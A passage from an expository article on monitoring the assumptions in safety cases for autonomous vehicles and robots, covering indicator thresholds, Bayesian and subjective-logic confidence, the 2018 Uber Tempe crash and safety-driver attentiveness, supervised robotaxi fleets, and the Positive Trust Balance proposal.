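- F followed by G returns an outline of the original argument, which may contain more reasoning than the outline.

If the requirements hold, every measurable part of the argument has an indicator and every indicator has a purpose. But a consistent safety case can still contain a badly chosen threshold or a wrong probability. The definition also leaves out changes to the risk model, such as replacing a barrier.

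Denney and Pai have built part of this into AdvoCATE, their software for safety cases. It imports measurements and shows in green or red whether each indicator meets its condition. So far it passes only average values through the risk model. A barrier that worked in 24 of 32 tests therefore produces the same risk estimate as one that worked in 2,400 of 3,200, although the larger sample makes the second estimate much more reliable.

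### Looking for what could defeat a claim

A risk model helps only with the causes and barriers that engineers have put into it. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy search more widely. They go through the safety argument piece by piece and consider what could happen in service to undermine each claim or item of evidence. Every such challenge then needs a monitor. One of the chains in their self-driving car example runs as follows:

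1. Claim: the test platform is sufficiently representative of the real car.
2. Challenge: someone has changed the car since it entered service.
3. Counter-evidence: a report of a change to the vehicle.
4. Monitor: physical changes, such as new sensors or processors, that may affect the software's performance.
5. Trigger: notification of any such modification.

The monitor is a reporting procedure that uses no sensor in the car. It works only if the garage that replaces a camera tells the people responsible for the safety case. Other monitors in the example raise a challenge when the last camera calibration is more than six months old or when camera images fall outside the range covered in testing.

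The same approach would help with the taxiing aircraft. An engineer could challenge the 5% figure for hidden markings by supposing that an airport has postponed repainting its runway. Monitoring the airport's maintenance records could then provide a warning before any aircraft strayed from the line.

This method gives a reason for each monitor, but it cannot guarantee a complete list, because someone has to think of each challenge first. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy demonstrated it on a simplified example and left trials by independent engineers to future work. *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance* (Laxman, Jiby and colleagues, 2025) adds a step in which engineers first represent how uncertain they are about parts of the argument. The engineers then look for possible defeaters (reasons to doubt a claim) and derive indicators from them.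 The paper's case study is a driving function for construction zones.

### Choosing components by their effect on safety

A company with a good list of assumptions may still be unable to monitor them all. Developers often take the failure rates of hardware components from a handbook or a supplier, and Jaradat and Punnekkat propose a way to choose which of these components to monitor. Their example is a driverless warehouse vehicle that works near people and detects obstacles with two lidars.

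The engineers use a fault tree to calculate how many times more likely a loss of obstacle detection becomes once a given component has failed. The factor is about 26 for one lidar, since the other lidar still works, and about 13.6 million for the control system, because obstacle detection is then certain to fail. The engineers review the resulting ranking of components and may change it if, for example, they already have a dependable failure rate for a component near the top.

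Each chosen component has a safety contract that records the failure rate assumed in the design, the highest rate at which the vehicle still meets its safety requirement, and the parts of the fault tree and safety argument that rely on the assumed rate. For the control system, the assumed rate is 4 × 10⁻¹³ failures per hour and the maximum is 3.41 × 10⁻¹². If the observed rate reaches the maximum, the contract no longer holds, and engineers use its references to find the affected claims.

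The control system is a poor candidate for this kind of monitoring, though, because its maximum failure rate is one failure in 33 million years. If 100 vehicles ran continuously for a year and one control system failed, the observed rate would be more than 300,000 times the maximum. A year without failures would provide almost no evidence about whether the assumed rate is right.

A lidar's failure rate can rise from 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.63 × 10⁻⁶ per hour before the vehicle misses its requirement. At that higher rate, the fleet's 200 lidars would have about three failures a year in total, enough for the operator to notice. The ranking identifies the components that matter most for safety, but engineers also have to check whether the fleet is large enough to test the assumption. For the control system, they will need other evidence, such as laboratory tests, or a design that tolerates its failure.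 Jaradat and Punnekkat's calculations use the example's design rather than data from vehicles in service.

### Combining confidence in several assumptions

Some assumptions matter only in certain situations. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that must inspect a pipeline and avoid obstacles. Engineers verified mathematically that it does both, provided certain assumptions hold.

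Three assumptions always matter: the vehicle is in a position covered by the verification, it moves as the model predicts, and it measures its distance and heading to the pipeline accurately enough. If it has detected an obstacle, its estimate of the obstacle's distance must also be accurate. If it has detected none, it must not have missed one. Expressing these conditions as a logical formula keeps irrelevant assumptions from lowering the overall confidence.

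The next step is to estimate the probability that each assumption currently holds and to combine the estimates. In Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, the basic rule for two assumptions that must both hold is multiplication:

M = M₁ × M₂

If one monitor outputs 0.9 and the other 0.8, the combined confidence is their product, 0.72. A weighted average was also tried, but it can mislead. With confidences of 0.95 and 0.10, the product is 0.095, but the equally weighted average is 0.525, even though one of the two necessary assumptions is very likely false.

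Multiplying the probabilities presumes that the assumptions are independent. Suppose two assumptions each hold 90% of the time and fail only together, in murky water. Both then hold 90% of the time, but the product is 81%, which is too pessimistic and causes unnecessary alarms. The error is more dangerous with backup systems, because shared failures, such as a camera and a lidar both failing in low sun, make the estimate too optimistic.

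Ruchkin and colleagues also derived a limit on the product's error under several simplifying conditions. If the monitors' confidences are wrong by at most e₁ and e₂ and their outputs have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the average error of the product is at most σ₁σ₂ + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂, or 4e₁e₂ if that is larger. For two monitors that are each wrong by at most 5 percentage points and have standard deviations of 0.2, the limit is about 14 percentage points.

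The researchers tested the method on a simulated underwater vehicle that had to make a sharp turn near a pipeline. The vehicle counted as safe at a given moment if it stayed between 10 and 50 metres from the pipeline for the next 30 seconds. One monitor estimated whether the verification covered the vehicle's position and heading. The other checked whether the vehicle was moving as the model predicted, since it often moved differently when a fin got stuck. Each run had a 33% chance of a stuck fin, and the researchers collected 194 runs.

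A common score for such a monitor is the probability that it assigns higher confidence to a randomly chosen safe moment than to a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing scores 0.5. The two monitors scored 0.80 and 0.66 separately, and the product of their confidences scored 0.82, only slightly better than the first monitor alone. A Bayesian combination scored 0.92, but it needs recordings of both monitors' outputs and of whether the assumptions actually held, which are much easier to get in a simulator than at sea.

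When the assumptions failed, the vehicle remained safe only 6% of the time. This matters because a monitor of assumptions gives useful warnings only if broken assumptions usually lead to trouble. The probability of being safe is

P(safe) = P(assumptions hold) + P(safe despite a violation) × P(violation)

since verification guarantees safety whenever the assumptions hold. With a combined confidence of 0.72 and the 6% figure, this comes to about 0.74. Confidence in the assumptions is then a slightly cautious estimate of safety. If the vehicle usually survived violations, the same confidence would be far too low and would trigger many needless interventions.

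The product was still overconfident at times, and in its worst confidence band it overestimated the probability of safety by 18 percentage points on average. Squaring the product removed this overconfidence on average but raised its typical error from 11 to 24 points. An operator would have to decide how many needlessly aborted missions to accept in exchange for less overconfidence.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

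A confidence of 0.5 can mean that the evidence is evenly divided or that there is hardly any evidence. Herd and Heinemann's method for the construction-cone detector distinguishes these cases by using subjective logic, which assigns separate values to belief, disbelief and uncertainty.

The update after each batch of ten frames has two steps. The first adds the clean frames and violations to the earlier evidence, which reduces uncertainty whether the new evidence is favourable or not. If the batch contained violations, the second applies a penalty that moves some belief to disbelief. The penalty comes from *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2025), which uses it to represent the effect of a defeater on a claim.

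In one simulated scenario, belief in the detector starts high but with considerable uncertainty, and then violations accumulate. The table shows a similar case with invented starting values and a batch of seven clean frames and three violations. The batch alone gives a disbelief of 0.25, and the calculation assumes that the penalty moves the same share of the belief.

| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
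|---|---|---|---|
| Before the batch | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| After adding the ten frames | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| After the penalty | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

Uncertainty has halved, even though the evidence was unfavorable. Ten clean frames would instead have raised belief to 0.88. After the penalty, reaching that level takes six clean batches. In another of Herd and Heinemann's scenarios, a short drive at night provides much less evidence and leaves some uncertainty, which suggests that the developer should collect more night-time data.

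The penalty makes the method react quickly, but it changes what the numbers mean. An ordinary Bayesian update on the same frames, with the usual neutral prior, would lower the expected share of clean frames from 86% to 78%. With the penalty, the figure is 60%. Herd and Heinemann depart from Bayesian statistics deliberately because they want a violation to have an immediate effect, but this means engineers shouldn't treat the result as a measured success rate in a risk model.

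Belief in a claim also differs from the success rate the claim is about. Suppose a claim requires 95% of frames to be clean, and after many thousands of frames the share of clean frames is steady at 90%. The claim is then almost certainly false, yet adding up the evidence without the penalty would leave belief in the claim close to 0.9. Engineers can avoid this by choosing a threshold for whole batches that matches the claim.

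A weakened assumption should also reduce confidence in the claims above it. In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) treat an assumption as a condition on a claim. Suppose engineers are 80% confident that the markings are visible often enough, and 95% confident that taxiing is safe if they are. If the claim that taxiing is safe would have no support without that assumption, their confidence in it should be at most 76%. Engineers need to judge separately how confident they are in a claim if its assumption is false, and the number of such judgements grows with the size of the argument.

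### Three readings of the same ten operations

The aircraft's perception failover lets us compare the methods on the same data. The subjective-logic figures below start from the 32 flight tests and use the same penalty rule as the cone example.

| Method | Result of four failures in ten operations | What an engineer learns | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Violation, since the limit is two | The claim needs investigation now | How much the risk has changed |
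| Bayesian update | Integrity falls from 75% to 71.4%; with the update for markings, overrun risk rises by 49% | The estimated size of the change | Whether the flight tests still apply |
| Subjective logic | Belief falls from 0.71 to 0.45, disbelief rises from 0.24 to 0.50, uncertainty is 0.05 | How far the evidence now counts against the claim | How likely an overrun is |

The threshold is the easiest to act on, because the operator can agree on a response in advance. But even an unchanged barrier would have about a 22% chance of failing four or more times in ten operations, so the violation alone is weak evidence that relaxing the barrier did any harm. With a threshold, good results also don't increase confidence. Ten operations without a failure would leave the indicator green, whereas the Bayesian estimate of integrity would rise to 81%.

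For a provisional assumption, it makes sense to let the threshold trigger a temporary restriction and to use the Bayesian estimate when deciding whether to lift it. The operator could, for example, restore the earlier disengagement limit at once and then investigate how often the markings were hidden. Subjective logic is most useful early in a pilot, when the operator may have seen no problems only because there is little data. Herd and Heinemann likewise regard their method and Denney and Pai's as complementary.

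Ruchkin and colleagues have tested their methods in simulation, as have Herd and Heinemann, while Denney and Pai, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, and Jaradat and Punnekkat have demonstrated theirs on worked examples. None of these studies tested whether the method could detect a false assumption in a fleet in service. Herd, Kelly and colleagues say that adoption of numerical confidence methods in practice is still weak, mainly because the methods take extra effort and come with too little guidance. A company starting a pilot today will find it much easier to set thresholds than to justify the probabilities that the other methods require.

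## Uber's road tests in Arizona: assuming that a safety driver will intervene

When a company tests an immature self-driving car on public roads, the main barrier against an accident is a safety driver, rather than equipment as in the taxiing example. The company expects its software to make dangerous mistakes, and the test is acceptable only if the driver catches them.

Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, set out what the safety case for such a test has to establish:

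- The driver is alert and can respond in time when the automation fails.
- The driver then handles the failure well enough.
- The car fails in ways, and at a frequency, that a human can supervise effectively.

### Why a better car can crash more often

Koopman and Osyk treat the car and the driver as one combined system. Its mishaps include every dangerous failure that the driver doesn't correct:

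mishap rate = rate of dangerous failures × probability that the driver fails to correct one

People pay less attention to a machine they rarely have to intervene in, so the probability can change as the software improves. If it stayed constant, every improvement would make testing safer. The table uses invented figures to show what can happen instead as the software matures.

| Stage | Dangerous failures | Driver fails to correct | Mishaps |
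|---|---|---|---|
| Early | One per 100 miles | 1 in 1,000 | One per 100,000 miles |
| Middle | One per 2,000 miles | 1 in 20 | One per 40,000 miles |
| Late | One per million miles | 1 in 2 | One per 2 million miles |

Between the early and middle stages, failures become 20 times less frequent, but the driver becomes 50 times more likely to miss one, so mishaps become two and a half times more frequent. The car now fails too rarely to keep the driver alert, but still often enough that it needs an alert driver to be safe. A company should therefore tighten supervision at this stage, even though the car's improvement might tempt it to relax supervision.

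The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed the research on this effect, known as automation complacency, in its report on a fatal Uber crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Studies of air traffic control, aviation crashes and simulated industrial monitoring all found it, and people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. A company can't learn from this research how attentive its own drivers are, so it has to measure that.

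The formula leaves out crashes that the driver causes by taking over. Uber's records include one, in which the operator swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's self-driving unit had fitted with its own sensors and software. It was driving itself at about 44 mph, with one safety driver at the wheel (Uber called them operators). The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds before the impact from the car's data and an inward-facing camera.

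| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts that she is stationary or travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still not in the car's path | Looking down |
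| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and withholds braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | Car hits Herzberg at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

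The software tracked Herzberg until the impact but never recognized that she was walking across the road. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's operators routinely encountered such pedestrians, and their training covered these encounters. In effect, the company was relying on its operators to handle a known gap in the software.

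Uber also relied on the safety driver in emergencies. The engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they had the software delay braking for one second whenever avoiding a collision required very hard braking. The driver was supposed to take over during that second, but the car gave no alert when it began. In Tempe the car covered about 60 feet in that time. The software then calculated that its permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, and it was designed not to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

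The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself. Uber and Volvo believed the two systems' radars would interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

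The operator was the only remaining safeguard. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, with Herzberg about 243 feet ahead. Full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or at least reduced its severity.

Uber therefore assumed that the operator would be attentive and that an attentive operator could correct the software's mistakes in time. The second assumption was probably true in this case.

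### What Uber recorded

Uber's camera recorded evidence against the second part of the assumption throughout the trip. The car was moving for 31.5 minutes on public roads before the crash, and the operator spent 34% of that time looking down at the bottom of the centre console. In the nearly three minutes before impact, she looked there 23 times. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds and came one lap earlier, on the stretch of road where the crash happened. Her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip.

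The measures that Uber did track gave no warning. The operator had finished three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times with the automation on. She had no reprimands and had received a performance award a few months earlier.

Uber banned phone use at the wheel. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it examined camera footage and caught 18 operators breaking the ban. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, but it did not treat the violations as evidence against the assumption that operators would intervene when needed, on which every test drive depended. It couldn't calculate how common the problem was, because it recorded only the checks that found a violation. Finding 18 violations in 20 checks would be far more alarming than finding 18 in 20,000. Managers told investigators that they checked rarely, usually after someone had reported a possible violation. The NTSB found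 no evidence that anyone had watched this operator's footage before the crash.

Uber could have monitored whether operators were watching the road without installing new equipment. A supervisor could have looked at 20 random stills taken while the car was moving and flagged the trip if the operator was looking down in at least four. This check would have flagged about 95% of trips by an operator who looked down 34% of the time, and about 2% of trips by one who looked down 5% of the time. Uber's Tempe centre had 16 supervisors for 254 operators, so checking one trip per operator would have required each supervisor to review about 320 stills.

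Uber weakened the human barrier during the same period. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people, one ready to take over and one who logged unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to a single operator. It reasoned that a new tablet had made logging simple enough, and the change let it put more cars on the road. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two safety drivers. The NTSB pointed out that the second person could also spot hazards and remind the driver to stay alert. Safe miles driven with two people were weak evidence that cars with one operator would be safe, and Uber checked too little video to know whether operators had become less attentive.

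Uber also had not decided in advance how it would respond to inattentive drivers. It could have decided, for example, to end a trip after one very long glance away from the road, and to bring back the second operator in every car if supervisors flagged more than a set share of trips. It adopted measures of this kind only after the crash. When testing resumed in December 2018, each car again carried two people, and a new camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber also cut the maximum driving time per shift from 10 hours to 4, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay. The cars drove at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

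The chime might not have saved Herzberg if it had first sounded during the operator's last glance. A chime three seconds into that glance would have left the operator about one second to look up, understand the situation and brake fully. An alert supervisor who received a report about the 26.5-second glance, more than 20 minutes before the crash, would have had time to tell the operator to stop the test drive.

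### Measuring whether a driver would intervene

Gaze is the most practical indicator because it provides data every second, even on days when the car makes no mistakes. Good gaze data rule out the kind of distraction seen in Tempe, but they don't show that the driver would notice a subtle error, because a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else.

Reaction time is closer to what the safety case needs, and the Tempe trip supplied one measurement. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car sounded an alert that the automation was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later. The car gave no alert about the software's mistakes regarding Herzberg until 0.2 seconds before impact, so reaction times to alerts may greatly underestimate how long operators take to respond to silent failures.

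A company can also count near misses, where the driver corrected a failure late, for example with less than one second to spare. These are the best early warning of a mishap, but they become scarce as the software improves. In the middle stage of the earlier example, the driver misses 1 failure in 20. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no worse than that, drivers would have to correct about 60 dangerous failures in a row. This takes 120,000 miles if the software fails once per 2,000 miles, and 60 million miles if it fails once per million.

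Even then, the result would be an average over all drivers. If the 60 failures fell at random among 254 operators, about four in five operators would never have faced one, and their ability to intervene would be untested. Staged emergencies can partly test it, and Uber's training included motorised dummies on a closed course. But a trainee on a test track expects something to happen, unlike an operator driving the same route for the 74th time.

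Limits on shift length are easy to enforce, but they address fatigue, which played no part in the Tempe crash as far as the NTSB could establish. The operator had been driving for about 45 minutes, well within even the stricter limit that Uber later adopted.

MITRE (2021), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, was more pessimistic. It argued that humans make such poor safety drivers that staged deployment relying on them may not be feasible, partly because drivers lack formal training in their automated vehicles. This is less true of professional test drivers, but Uber's operator had such training and still did not intervene in time. The case for supervised testing is stronger when the company continuously measures the driver's attention, keeps speeds low and has a second barrier, such as independent emergency braking.

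### Supervised fleets in 2025 and 2026

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. It last amended the requirement in 2025. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, analysed reports in which the automation was engaged at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. This window includes crashes in which the driver switched the automation off by grabbing the wheel at the last moment, as the Tempe operator did 0.02 seconds before impact. Espeland presented the results as descriptive statistics and made no claims about safety.

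Outsiders can't calculate how reliable safety drivers are from crash reports, because the reports leave out the failures that drivers corrected. In May 2026, for example, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, whose cars carry Uber passengers in Texas. The cars had changed lanes into other vehicles and failed to avoid objects in the road. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) gives the fleet size as about 200 vehicles. *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* (Jones, 2026) reports 16 crashes, one of them with a minor injury. All 16 happened under human supervision, but only one crash report noted that the safety monitor had tried to intervene.

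This looks bad for the supervisors, though the reports may leave out some attempts to intervene, and in some crashes another driver turned into the Avride car and may have left the monitor no time to react. According to *Avride Autonomous Vehicle Crashes Investigated by Feds*, the company said that a trained safety operator was supervising in every incident, that most incidents happened at low speed, and that other road users triggered many of them. But an operator's training and presence don't show that the operator was paying attention. The sixteen crashes also don't show how many dangerous failures the supervisors corrected, which could be 16,000 or four.

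Avride also said that incidents had become steadily rarer relative to its mileage, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. A falling crash rate benefits other road users, but it could result from better software or more attentive supervisors. In August 2026 Avride recalled 223 vehicles for a software update. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), explained that the software could make inaccurate sideways manoeuvres with high confidence. Such failures are difficult to supervise, because software that assigns high confidence to a wrong manoeuvre has no basis for alerting anyone first.

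Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors on board. For months, it asked NHTSA to withhold parts of its crash reports as confidential business information. In May 2026, Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reported from the unredacted versions that in at least two crashes, a remote operator was driving the car while a safety monitor sat behind the wheel. In one, the monitor had asked for help, and the remote operator sped up, drove over a kerb and hit a metal fence.

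Here the intervention itself led to the crash, so a company that uses remote driving needs indicators for its remote staff too. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of SAE Level 3, 4, and 5* (2019) covers only test drivers inside the vehicle.

Neither Avride nor Tesla appears to have published gaze data, reaction times or the number of failures that its supervisors corrected. They may well collect such data, but outsiders can't check the assumption that supervisors are attentive.

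### Why a good record with a driver is not enough

Tesla started testing cars without human monitors on board in December 2025, though Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut* cited a tracker that had found no more than eight of them by the following March. *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla's Cybercab rollout* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the company began carrying passengers in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel for a safety driver to use. A company that removes the safety driver needs to know how often its software fails dangerously, but a crash record from supervised driving measures only how often the software and the driver fail together.

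Two hypothetical test programmes each have one crash per 100,000 miles, although one has much more reliable software. In programme A, the software fails every 100 miles and the safety driver misses 1 failure in 1,000. In programme B, it fails every 50,000 miles and the driver misses half of the failures. Without drivers, A's cars would crash every 100 miles and B's every 50,000.

Counting interventions helps to distinguish them, but engineers have to judge for each one whether the car would have crashed without it. Uber asked its safety drivers to label a takeover as "critical" on a tablet if the situation was potentially hazardous. Cautious drivers will take over when the car would have coped, which makes the software look worse than it is. If a driver misses a mistake that causes no harm, it may never be counted.

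The software may also depend on the driver by design. Uber's one-second delay made some sense, but only with an attentive operator on board. The operators also had to make sure that the car wasn't tested in heavy rain or snow. Before removing them, Uber would have had to change the software and find another way to monitor the weather, and its supervised miles would then have been evidence about a different system. In a talk, the dependability researcher Lorenzo Strigini (2021) noted that the safety gained from a monitor depends on which hazardous states the main system gets into. Drivers who reliably corrected the old version's mistakes may therefore miss those of the new one.

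Uber's record before the crash also looked better than it was. Its cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles if each was a full lap. Uber's list of earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, going back to September 2016, included none in which a car hit a pedestrian. But at best, 560,000 miles without such a crash would show with 95% confidence that they happened less than about once in 187,000 miles. That figure applied to cars with operators, and for most of the period the cars had two. *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) proposed basing the decision to remove the driver on a combination of road testing, engineering rigour, feedback from operation and a transparent safety culture.

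## The first driverless release: the Positive Trust Balance proposal

In their 2020 proposal, Koopman and Wagner describe a circular problem for a company that wants to remove its safety drivers. Only large-scale driverless operation can produce enough data to show with high confidence that the cars are safe, but the company can't justify starting without that confidence. Supervised testing can't provide enough data because it would take more miles than the company can afford, and the company would have to repeat them before every software update.

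Traditional safety engineering treats a product's design as safe enough for the whole production run by the time the first unit is sold. Apart from recalls, nobody expects to change the product later to make it safe. Koopman and Wagner doubt that any practical amount of testing can support that claim for a car that relies on machine learning.

Koopman and Wagner's proposal, Positive Trust Balance, lets a company release its cars with less confidence in their safety than usual in exchange for stricter feedback from operation. The name adapts "positive risk balance", the common requirement that self-driving cars be at least as safe as human drivers, and the proposal assumes some version of this requirement as the target. The company needs good evidence that it will meet the target, but the error bars may still include unacceptable outcomes. For example, it might expect one fatal crash per 200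 million miles but be unable to rule out one per 20 million, while American drivers have roughly one per 100 million. The claim that the cars are safer than human drivers is then an aggressive assumption, which the company may keep only while the data from operation support it.

### What ten billion miles leave out

Koopman and Wagner imagine a developer that simulates 10 billion miles of driving, using 100 million miles of recorded road data, and checks the simulations against 10 million miles of road tests. Even this very large programme has 100 simulated miles for every recorded one. The simulator can vary the events in the recordings, but it will include a kind of event that they lack only if an engineer thinks to add it.

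A kind of event that happens once per 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the recordings and a 90% chance of being absent from the road tests. One such kind would add little risk, but there may be many. Suppose there are 1,000, all equally rare. The recordings will lack about 368 of them, and a car in service will meet one of these every 272,000 miles on average. If one such encounter in 100 is fatal, the unseen events alone will cause a death every 27 million miles. There would still be a 69% chance of no such death in the 10 million test miles.

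A billion recorded miles would capture almost all of these events. But suppose there are 100,000 kinds instead, each occurring once per 10 billion miles. Cars would still meet a rare event about once per 100,000 miles, yet a billion recorded miles would miss 90% of the kinds. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that it could make the usual cycle of driving, failing and fixing unworkable.

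The developer can at least get a rough idea of the problem by counting how often the road tests encounter kinds of event that the recordings lack. The tests would produce about 37 such encounters if there were 1,000 kinds of event, and about 99 if there were 100,000.

The shortage of data has continued since the first driverless services launched. Koopman wrote in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* (2026) that no company yet had enough data to draw a statistically credible conclusion about fatality rates.

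### The four parts

Positive Trust Balance combines validation, engineering rigour, feedback and safety culture. Validation means as much analysis, simulation and testing as is reasonably practicable. Engineering rigour means following established standards wherever they apply, such as ISO 26262 for failures of a car's electronics and software. It also means avoiding known mistakes, such as training a machine-learning component on the data reserved for validating it.

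Koopman and Wagner rely on UL 4600's safety performance indicators, especially near misses, for feedback. Their proposal requires the company to investigate every incident and correct its causes before the accidents form a clear trend, which a traditional recall requires.

Most of the safeguards against abuse come from safety culture. Koopman and Wagner reject the argument that the first release can meet a low standard because updates will fix the bugs later. A developer may not release a car that it suspects is unacceptably dangerous and wait for fatal crashes to confirm the suspicion. Nor may it neglect well-known practice in other areas because machine-learning practice is immature. Even a small pilot requires a decision that the cars are expected to be safe enough at that scale.

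These rules exclude a careless release, but Koopman and Wagner set no minimum level of confidence. A company that is 60% sure of beating human drivers and one that is 99% sure could both say they expect an acceptable result.

### The arithmetic of a doubtful assumption

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, offer a simple way to calculate what the missing confidence costs. A safety case claims that the probability of an accident on one trip is at most q_L. The assessors have confidence p_L that this claim is true. If it is false, they are sure only that the probability is no higher than some much larger value, q_H. The expected risk on the next trip is then at most

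p_L × q_L + (1 − p_L) × q_H

With 99% confidence in a probability of 10⁻⁹ and a worst case of 10⁻³, this gives

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

The bound is 10,000 times the claimed value, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. Improving the claim to 10⁻¹² would barely change the bound, but raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9% would cut it to 10⁻⁶.

If the accident in question is a fatal crash and a trip is ten miles long, human drivers have such an accident on about one trip in 10 million, a probability of 10⁻⁷. The claim would make the car a hundred times safer than human drivers, while the bound would still allow it to be a hundred times more dangerous than they are.

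This is a difficulty for Positive Trust Balance, because Koopman and Wagner treat expected safety and the uncertainty about it separately, while in Bishop and colleagues' formula that uncertainty raises the expected risk itself. A company may therefore find its expected risk acceptable only because it left out the possibility that its safety argument is wrong.

The example's worst case is pessimistic for a car that has been through a large test programme. Over ten million test miles, or a million ten-mile trips, a car with a fatal failure on one trip in 1,000 would have failed about 1,000 times. Its developer would have noticed, provided the tests resembled real service and engineers could tell which crashes the safety drivers had prevented. If the tests justify a worst case of 10⁻⁵ per trip, the bound falls to about 10⁻⁷, the same as for human drivers. Validation therefore helps by lowering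 the worst case, and engineering rigour helps by making a false claim less likely.

Bishop and colleagues also recommend preparing a weaker claim to fall back on. Suppose the assessors are 90% confident that the probability is at most 10⁻⁶ even if the original claim is false. If they keep the original worst case of 10⁻³ for the remaining 10%, the bound drops from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶. A backup braking system that doesn't depend on the assumption in doubt could justify such a fallback.

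The weak point is the basis for a figure like 99%. Bishop and colleagues suggest that companies and regulators study how often past safety claims were wrong, and how badly. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as reminders that even expensive assessments can fail. Accident-free trips also raise confidence, but slowly.

### A million trips with a monitor

The formula covers only the next trip, but the benefit of a monitor builds up over many trips. The table therefore extends the example to a million trips, as an illustration that is not in Bishop and colleagues' paper. It keeps the 1% doubt and the worst case of 10⁻³, and assumes that the company stops the cars or removes the danger as soon as it detects that the assumption is false.

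| What the monitor achieves | Mishaps if the assumption is false | Bound on expected mishaps |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 1,000 | 10 |
| Always catches a false assumption within 10,000 trips | 10 | 0.10 |
| Catches it within 10,000 trips nine times in ten | 109 | 1.09 |
| Catches it within 5,000 trips nine times in ten | 104.5 | 1.05 |
| Catches it within 10,000 trips 99 times in 100 | 19.9 | 0.20 |

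Human drivers would have about 0.1 fatal crashes in the same million trips. A monitor that catches every false assumption lowers the bound to that figure, which is a strong argument for Positive Trust Balance. If the monitor misses one false assumption in ten, the bound is about 1.1, eleven times the human figure.

Missed detection causes almost all of that difference. Of the 1.09 expected mishaps, 1.0 comes from the one case in ten that nobody notices. Detecting the others twice as fast barely helps, while missing only 1 in 100 cuts the total by more than four fifths. A company with a limited budget should therefore look for kinds of failure that its indicators would miss before speeding up alarms for the failures they already cover.

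People would also be unlikely to experience the expected ten mishaps, because there is a 99% chance of almost none and a 1% chance of about a thousand.

Milder errors are harder to catch. If a false assumption that leads to one mishap per 100,000 trips goes unnoticed for a million trips, it adds 0.1 to the bound, as much as the severe error that the company always catches. Once a company has ruled out severe dangers by testing, most of the remaining errors are mild, and it can't find them quickly by counting crashes.

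### Whether warning signs come first

Koopman and Wagner expect near misses to reveal such errors. They concede that a company can be unlucky, but argue that if near misses are much more common than losses, correcting the causes of near misses builds confidence faster than losses occur. At the earlier ratio of 100 near misses per mishap, a company would probably notice even the severe error in the table within a hundred trips, before anyone was hurt.

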